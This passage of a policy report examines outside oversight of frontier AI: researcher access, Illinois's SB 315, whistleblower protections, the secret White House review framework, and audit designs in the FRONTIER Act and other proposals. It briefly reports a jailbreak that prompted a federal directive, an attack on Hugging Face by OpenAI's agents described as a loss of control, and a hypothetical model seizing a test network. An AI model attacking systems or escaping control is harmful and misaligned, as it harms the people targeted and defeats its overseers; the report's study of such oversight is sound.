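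The objection is stronger for deeper access. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and access to the model's internals could in some cases help someone recover part of the weights. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A version without safeguards could also help a criminal plan a cyberattack.

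Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use. A tester can study a model's internal activity through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record what each tester did. More advanced tools, such as sealed computing environments that keep both the model and the test private, are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models. All these measures take the developer's staff time, so the deepest access is practical only for a limited number of researchers, while protection for black-box testing could cover many more.

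A developer may also be able to share only part of a model's internals. In the lie-detection experiment, one internal layer provided most of the benefit. But a developer should not choose which layer to share without knowing what the test is for, because the layer nearest the input also mattered for catching manipulated answers.

### Open-weight models as a partial substitute

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by studying open-weight models. A downloaded model does not change unless the researcher changes it, so another team can repeat an experiment on the same version years later. No company can close a researcher's account or restrict access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues could run their lie-detection tests because the weights of all four language models were public.

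Open-weight models also help when a closed model's safeguards block legitimate work. According to the disclose.io review, Hugging Face's staff first tried commercial models while investigating the July break-in, but safety filters blocked their requests. They then used an open-weight model on their own computers.

However, results from one model may not apply to another. Given only the text of a reply, the lie-detection probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. If two open-weight models of similar size differ this much, a researcher cannot assume that a closed model behaves like either.

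Tests on an open-weight model also miss weaknesses in the filters, instructions and software around a closed one, and running the largest open-weight models requires expensive hardware. An open-weight model is therefore most useful for developing a test and understanding why a failure happens. To find out whether a closed model fails in the same way, the researcher still has to run the test on that model.

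## Civil society groups: outside checks with penalties behind them

Civil society groups want the law to require outside checks and to let officials punish a company that lies about its safety work, because researchers can show that a model is unsafe but cannot make its developer fix it. These groups include consumer organizations, civil-liberties and child-safety campaigners, and nonprofits that work on the dangers of advanced AI.

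Civil society groups argue that a company describing its own conduct has a conflict of interest. It chooses what to measure and what to leave out, and a frank description may cost it sales. On 16 September 2026, 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the US Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they called for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies.

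Supporters of audits often compare them with the checks on public companies. In the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Bruce Barcott points out that accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. But the risk of collapse did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving false accounts, so the example also supports having officials who can investigate for themselves.

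### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the US law closest to the groups' position. The state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. The legislature finished passing it on 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. At the signing, Governor Pritzker said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people, the Daily Herald reported.

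SB 315 copies much of California's SB 53, including its computing and revenue thresholds, the ten framework subjects and the grounds for redaction. Where California's and New York's laws differ, Illinois generally chose the stricter version, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The duties start at different times:

| Duty | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
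| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | 1 January 2027 (the text sets no later date) |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
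| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, if later |

Cooley gives 2028 as the start date for the whole law, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 2027, with the audit and some other duties starting a year later. The law's text supports Latham & Watkins, since it requires the disclosure statement from January 2027.

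That statement is essentially a registration form. A large developer must give its business names, its Illinois offices, its major owners and three contacts, and renew the statement every year. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the past five years, but a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement, but the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

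The annual audit is the law's main innovation. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material breach and the reasons for it. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have been given the authority to carry out the developer's safety commitments.

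The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, and DLA Piper found no provision that expressly entitles them to the full report. The attorney general may therefore have to decide whether to sue a company based on a report that the company has redacted. The developer must keep the full version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a court could still order the company to produce it.

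Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. It uses California's narrow definition of an incident and its 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials do not have to review those reports. The public will not be able to obtain companies' incident reports under the state's freedom-of-information law, but from January 2029 the agency must produce an annual report like California's.

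Only the attorney general can sue under the act, seeking up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover unreported incidents, missing audits, breaches of the developer's own framework and false statements about catastrophic risk. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident violates the act but faces no civil penalty under it.

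Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Those uses are much of what civil society groups hope for, but the risk also gives a company a reason to have its lawyers limit what it puts in writing.

SB 315 does not meet the groups' demand for government standards, because a developer with an undemanding framework can pass the audit by following that framework. A developer may comply with federal rules instead of Illinois's only if those rules include equivalent independent audits, which makes the audit harder to avoid. The law also bars the state's cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

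### What employees can reveal

An auditor depends largely on the records a company keeps, and a company reports only the incidents that fit the legal definition. Neither an audit nor an incident report would necessarily show that a manager had cut a test short to meet a release date, or that the company had cited security to redact an embarrassing result, but an employee might know about both. In their September letter, the groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" among their reasons for asking the Senate to act.

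DLA Piper notes that Illinois adopted California's protections for employees who manage critical safety risks, and that New York's RAISE Act lacks them. In Illinois, these employees can take their concerns to the agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A large developer must send monthly updates on its investigation to anyone who reports through its anonymous internal channel. It must also share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except that a report accusing a director or officer does not go to that person.

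The Illinois protections have several weaknesses. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role may not be covered, and journalists are not among the permitted recipients of reports. The act does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a penalty, and it creates no right to sue, so a dismissed employee would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. The clause that keeps employees' reports out of freedom-of-information releases also appears to contain a drafting mistake, because it refers to Section 30 when the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. An employee deciding whether to contact the state could reasonably worry that the report would not stay confidential.

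The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced as matching bills in Congress in May 2025, would protect more people by covering employees and contractors in any role. They could report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law involving AI, and substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger was not catastrophic. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide in time, go to federal court. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. These would help an engineer who expected to lose a well-paid job, whereas a fine on the company would go to the state.

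### Which harms should the checks cover?

Civil society groups have different priorities for outside checks. SB 315 uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires mass casualties or huge property damage from a single incident. A model that unfairly rejects 100,000 job applicants would not meet that definition. Nor would a chatbot that encouraged self-harm in separate conversations with many teenagers, because no single incident would be large enough. The definition also leaves out ordinary privacy breaches and jobs lost to automation. An Illinois auditor would have no duty to look for these harms.

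The privacy group EPIC gives such harms priority. Its *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* says the White House's proposals for federal legislation failed to address any of "AI's most pressing harms". By contrast, the groups that wrote to the Senate in September treated standards for frontier models as the minimum for a federal law, and mentioned children's chatbot safety and whistleblower protection as also deserving attention. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety, signed that letter, so groups with a different main concern can still support a law on catastrophic risk.

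People who prioritize catastrophic risks can argue that no court could adequately compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* quotes Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 315, as saying that the bill puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". People who suffer discrimination or a privacy breach can sometimes use existing civil-rights and consumer laws, although they may struggle to prove what a closed model did. A bill limited to catastrophic risks may also attract more votes.

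The case for a wider law is that people are already losing jobs, loans and privacy, while most of the catastrophes are still forecasts. Legislators who have passed one AI law may also feel less pressure to pass another. But adding discrimination to SB 315 would achieve little, because the law selects models by computing power. That is a rough guide to whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but a small, cheap model can be just as biased as a large one when it ranks job applicants. Laws on particular uses fit these harms better, as California's audits of companion chatbots do for children's safety. The federal bill H.R. 8094 would also require information relevant to some of these harms.

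### The June directive that took two models offline

Outside checks depend on officials to act on what auditors and employees find, so many groups also want to know how officials use their power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

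The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. Later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic and the department then negotiated in private for 18 days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the August letter from five senators that Sen. Schiff's office published. The senators accepted that the concern might have been real. They asked what legal authority the administration was using, whether independent experts could take part in its testing, and how a company could challenge a decision.

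On 26 June OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such interventions amount to licensing. Trump's 2 June executive order states that its section on model reviews does not authorize mandatory licensing. But a developer may not feel free to refuse a request after seeing a competitor lose two products overnight.

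The White House rejects this description. It said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that the order created a voluntary process, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily. But it wants Congress to attach conditions, including mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

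### The unpublished framework for reviewing models

The June order also called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials briefed selected companies on the finished document on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia were among the companies with access. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that were not briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

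On 9 September, 28 organizations asked President Trump to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that a process that could restrict public access to powerful models needed public oversight, that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench them, and that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules. The organizations conceded that officials might have good reason to withhold parts of it.

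The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. Groups that disagree about whether the government should regulate AI can still agree that any rules it uses should be public. However, neither Americans for Prosperity nor R Street signed the letter to the Senate a week later. The signatories also included the National Fair Housing Alliance and an association of voice actors, whose members have little to do with cyberattacks or weapons.

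The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It later narrowed its request to four categories of document, including the framework, the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for the reviews. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). The records run to 60 pages, and the framework takes up seven of them.

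### The security case for secrecy

The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) explains that a published framework could show a hostile government what American officials check and what they overlook. The names of the trusted partners could also show thieves which organizations had access to an unreleased model. Companies might share less about a model's weaknesses if they expected the details to become public. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it had drawn up the partner list from companies' confidential customer lists.

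These are good reasons to withhold test methods and partners' names, but weaker reasons to withhold the whole framework. The June order classifies the tests of cyber capabilities and the threshold for covering a model, but it does not classify the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that, before the October refusal, a White House spokesperson defended keeping even unclassified material private, saying that officials were not going to "broadcast" it to everyone. In that remark, the spokesperson claimed a right to choose the audience but identified no danger from publication.

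The Next Web responds to the security argument that officials could publish who conducts a review, the timetable, and a company's right to challenge the result, all without revealing the contents of the tests. For the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed to a draft executive order, which it withheld under an exemption for internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice rather than a security exemption.

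The government could have released the framework with the sensitive passages blacked out, as developers are expected to do with their own documents under SB 315. But it told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that position by 6 November. The Freedom of Information Act allows a judge to read the seven pages in private and order the release of any part the exemptions do not cover.

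## Who audits, and what an audit certifies

An auditor can certify that a company kept its promises, or that the promises were good enough. Illinois's annual audit mainly checks whether the company kept its promises. The federal FRONTIER Act would require both checks, by different bodies. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including independent audits, and describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind.

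### Two audits in one bill

In the U.S. House of Representatives text of 22 July 2026, a developer's audit duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years, counted together with its affiliates:

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
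| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Compliance audit | Every year | Every year |
| Adequacy assessment | None | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

The audits would apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing would face neither audit. The under secretary of commerce who would run the system could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

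The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. An outside firm checks whether the developer has followed its published framework. The same rules prohibit financial ties and fees that depend on the result. The firm can see unredacted records but may not be allowed to take notes. It doesn't need a licence, but it must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety.

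An adequacy assessment goes further. A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) judges whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 20,000 people, which is 200 expected deaths a year. The model could pass if medical researchers were likely to save 1,000 lives a year with it, while a model with identical safeguards might fail if people used it mostly to write advertisements. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree, because nobody can estimate such numbers well for a new model, and a team that understands biological weapons may know little about the value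 of medical research.

The IVO has somewhat stronger rights of access than the compliance auditor. Developers may impose only security restrictions that are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe in its report any material limit on what it could examine.

Under the June discussion draft from the bill's sponsors, licensed IVOs would have checked both compliance and adequacy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on the same subject. The bill now divides the work, so companies that are already large enough would have to hire a compliance auditor within a year of enactment, even if no IVO has been licensed by then.

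### How an IVO gets and loses its licence

An applicant would have to submit a plan setting out its tests and methods, how it would keep those methods up to date, how it would recommend and check corrective action, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry. IVOs would also have to report their sources of funding and examine their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

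The under secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that had submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence, neglected its legal duties or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. An IVO would therefore have a strong reason to document any weakness it suspected.

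Licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over losses caused by a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the law and the under secretary's rules could not be found liable for willful misconduct. For example, a bank that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could still try to sue the developer, but not the IVO that had approved the safeguards.

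The case for immunity is that few organizations could insure themselves against damage on that scale. Without immunity, a small nonprofit might refuse the work or qualify its reports so heavily that nobody could use them. But fear of lawsuits is one reason accountants are careful. The bill gives compliance auditors no similar protection. Its section on verification sets no fines for an IVO that knowingly misrepresents its findings, so the main sanction would be losing its licence.

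### A weak framework under both audits

A very large developer's framework might promise to test each new model's hacking ability with 200 multiple-choice questions and to restrict access to any model that scores above 95%. If a model scored 88%, the executive named in the framework could approve an unrestricted release. A compliance auditor would then read the records, confirm that the company did what it had promised, and report substantial compliance.

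The IVO runs a different test, in which it gives the model hacking tools and a copy of a company's network. The model takes control of the network in seven of ten attempts. The questions had measured what the model knew about hacking, which is a poor guide to what it could do. The developer also had no evidence for setting the threshold at 95%. The IVO reports a material weakness and recommends using a realistic test and limiting access to vetted customers until the safeguards improve.

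Federal rules might prevent a case this crude, because the under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks. But the under secretary can't anticipate every bad test in a general rule, and a framework can cover every required subject but cover some badly.

If the IVO delivered its report on 1 March, the bill would set these deadlines:

| Latest date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
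| 1 March | 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time |
| 15 March | 14 | The developer tells the IVO how it will respond. It agrees to replace the test but refuses to restrict access |
| 22 March | 21 | The IVO sends the developer a signed opinion that this response is inadequate |
| 31 March | 30 | The developer sends the Commerce Department its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment |

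Officials and the developer receive the assessment on the same day, so the developer cannot see the final report first and negotiate softer findings. It could still argue with the IVO while the report is in draft.

The deadlines are shorter if circumstances change. An IVO that learned its earlier conclusions no longer held would have seven days to send a supplemental report, and the developer would have to complete its response within 21 days of receiving that report. If the IVO concluded that the danger was imminent, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

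### What follows an adverse opinion

The developer in the example would not automatically break the law by rejecting the IVO's recommendations. The verification penalties cover failures such as not hiring an IVO, denying it access, missing a report or misrepresenting the findings, but not inadequate safeguards in themselves. However, the under secretary's rules must address when corrective action is mandatory, so the department could turn some recommendations into legal duties.

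Procedural failures could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a developer that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe $365 million. A company just above the revenue threshold averages about $1.7 billion a year, so that would be more than a fifth of its annual revenue. The US attorney general could sue for the penalties or for a court order. State attorneys general who had joined the scheme could also sue, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold.

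The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A serious weakness that didn't pose such a risk might lead only to bad publicity and another assessment. This suits developers that want to keep the final decision on release, but it falls short of the binding government standards that civil society groups want.

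### How other designs divide the work

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would examine the whole organization, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions, because a well-tested model can still cause harm in a badly run company. The audits would cover catastrophic risks as well as faulty medical information, theft of users' data, addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm.

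Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. An AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

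The levels would make an audit harder to oversell. In the hacking example, a company could advertise a clean compliance audit, and customers might think it meant the model was safe. A label showing the audit's depth would help if customers knew what the levels meant. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. An audit of a model in January may be weak evidence about the same product in March, after the developer has updated the model and connected it to new software.

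Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that run evaluations or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions. They know the practical difficulties better than most people, but they would also gain work if governments adopted the proposal.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified outsiders test their most capable models, in addition to testing them internally. A developer can skip the outside testing if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Commission's AI Office judges the company's whole framework, which the code does not require the outside evaluators to do.

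The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced on 29 July, would add audits to the RAISE Act. A "third party verifier" would report each year on whether a large developer had followed its framework. The verifier would also check the developer's redactions, look for public statements that conflicted with the findings, and identify where the framework was too vague to judge compliance. It would flag a promise to use "appropriate methods" as too vague, but not the multiple-choice test, because that test is clear even though it is too easy to pass.

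Under the bill, developers could choose any verifier until 2029, as long as neither side had a financial stake in the other. After that, they could use only verifiers accredited by the state. The state would have until July 2028 to set rules on expertise, conflicts of interest and loss of accreditation, and could also temporarily bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs with frontier developers. A developer that broke the audit rules would face the RAISE Act's existing penalties. The bill went to an Assembly committee, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the legislature's two-year term ends at the close of 2026.

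### The ASSURE Act

California's newest proposal, the ASSURE Act (AB 1), would have the state, rather than the developer, assign evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. These "embedded evaluators" would be outside assessors who work inside the company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53 (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

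The bill responds partly to the incidents of summer 2026. Bauer-Kahan's office argues that the public knows about them largely because companies chose to disclose them. It also argues that it is unclear whether any of them, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the state. The ASSURE Act would cover such losses of control and give developers 24 hours to report them to the state, compared with 15 days under SB 53. If lives were at imminent risk, developers would have one hour to alert an authority. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

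The bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who strongly endorses the bill (*RTFB*, 2026). The state's attorney general and Department of Justice are formal co-sponsors, which he describes as rare, and some OpenAI employees have publicly supported the bill.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who approves auditors | What the auditor judges |
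|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Nobody | Whether the developer followed its framework |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Commerce Department | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Developer, on standard terms | An accreditation programme, under an "auditor of auditors" | Claims, systems and practices across the company |
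| EU code of practice | Developer | Nobody in advance | The model's systemic risks |
| New York A. 11636 | Developer | Nobody until 2029, then the state | Compliance, vagueness, redactions and public statements |
| ASSURE Act | The state | The state | The developer's safety practices, from inside the company |

An embedded evaluator sees decisions as staff make them, whereas an annual auditor reconstructs them from records. In the hacking example, the evaluator might hear an engineer call the multiple-choice test useless before the release. But an evaluator who works alongside the same staff for years can start to share their assumptions. US bank supervisors rotate the lead examiners they station at large banks partly for this reason, and California would probably need a similar rule.

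### Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit

Under most of these designs, the developer hires the auditor. An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if the law forbids tying its fee to the result.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain kinds of software to screen job applicants to publish a yearly bias audit. The auditor cannot be someone who helped build the software or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor divides the rate at which the software selects its members by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software picks 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The audit certifies only this calculation. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software.

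In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audit reports. Some of the other employers may not have used software that the law covers, but employers decide this for themselves and outsiders can't tell. Enforcement was weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same companies.

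New York City's experience is stronger evidence of problems with coverage and enforcement than of dishonest auditors. The FRONTIER Act is less vulnerable to those problems because large developers would have to register and the under secretary would publish the list, so anyone could see whose audit was missing.

The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules on independence. Very large online services must pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards, and cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Within a month of receiving recommendations, the company must set out how it will act on them or justify not doing so. This resembles the FRONTIER Act's 30-day process, except that under the Digital Services Act no outside body gives an opinion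 on the company's reply.

These audits have not replaced official investigations. Meta and TikTok had each been audited at least once before the Commission's preliminary finding against them over researchers' access to data. The auditors were not necessarily too lenient, since a company can ignore a critical report. But an auditor without an outside standard may end up applying the company's own, because many of the Act's duties are vague and the Commission's audit rules have companies supply the benchmarks they use to monitor their compliance.

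Financial auditing has the longest record. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors of public companies from selling those clients most consulting services, required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors, but the audited company still pays for the audit.

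PCAOB inspectors still found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for at least part of its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They deliberately pick many risky audits, so the average audit is probably better, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But accountants have had decades to agree on standards and train staff, and auditors of frontier models would start without that advantage.

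The most direct test of who should pay auditors comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India. Factories there hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the real level was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

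The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the new payment system alone. Measuring chimney smoke is also far simpler than judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and repeating a model assessment would not give such a clear right answer. Still, the result suggests that rules against financial interests leave much of the problem unsolved if the company keeps choosing the auditor.

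The FRONTIER Act includes one of these remedies, repeat measurements. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. An IVO could also lose its licence, but this check is weaker than it looks because catastrophes are rare, and a lenient IVO might keep its clients happy for years before anyone discovered its mistakes. Repeating a few assessments each year with a different IVO would make discovery much more likely.

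Under the bill, the developer chooses its IVO and presumably pays it. Very few companies would meet the bill's $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds, so an IVO might depend on one or two clients for most of its income. It could hardly afford to lose a client, yet it would have to show that it was independent of the industry. If the state assigned evaluators, as in the ASSURE Act, developers could not replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

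In a June policy framework quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic suggested funding evaluators through the government or a common pool. A pool financed by a levy on developers could work much like the Gujarat fund. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative payment models. In the meantime, they recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, that standard contracts make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry.

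### The independence of the federal testing centre

Government testers are an obvious alternative to private auditors because they do not need a developer's fees. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would give the leading role to the testing centre in the Commerce Department. But officials can come under pressure from politicians, who may want to help a domestic company, punish one that has criticized them, or avoid alarming news.

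Staff at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by PBS News, describes the centre as an independent division of the department and says the arrangement has raised concerns about that independence. Informal reporting makes a favourable test result harder to trust, especially since the government's framework for reviewing models remains unpublished. It does not prove that anyone has changed a result, and a White House has good reasons to want early news of a dangerous model.

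Licensing private bodies would not remove this problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary who grants and revokes IVO licences. An administration that disliked an IVO's conclusions could look for grounds to revoke its licence, but it would have to make one of the findings listed in the rules, and expert panels would advise on the decision. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry, but the bill does not require it to report on their independence from the administration.

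Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to make auditors more independent of the government. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, while the government would keep final approval of the nonprofit's standards. This would protect individual accreditation decisions from government influence better than the FRONTIER Act does, but officials could still influence the standards.

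### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Opponents of audit laws say the auditing profession barely exists. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They argued that the field lacked standard procedures and the resources for complex audits, and they wanted auditors to have recognized certification, a duty of confidentiality and legal responsibility for misconduct. These trade groups have an interest in delay, but supporters of audit laws largely agree with them about the state of the profession. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the profession without lowering its quality among their most urgent challenges.

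Stricter rules on independence make the shortage worse. Many people who can test a frontier model learned how at a frontier developer. A two-year waiting period would keep some of them out, and a ban on returning to the industry would discourage others from applying. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, so it would not need its own experts in every area, such as viruses, hacking and corporate governance. Subcontractors must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, and the IVO stays responsible for their work.

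California has begun to create the missing institutions. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The registry addresses part of the trade groups' complaint because officials could refer to a list of auditors who had accepted common rules.

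Under the July version of SB 813, a seven-member commission would write two standards for AI systems. The minimum standard would cover compliance with state law, and the advanced standard would identify systems that substantially exceeded it. Only auditors with proven expertise could become independent verification organizations (IVOs) and apply the advanced standard. Participation would be voluntary, and failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable, so the scheme would train auditors without guaranteeing them work on frontier models. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field where companies use AI.

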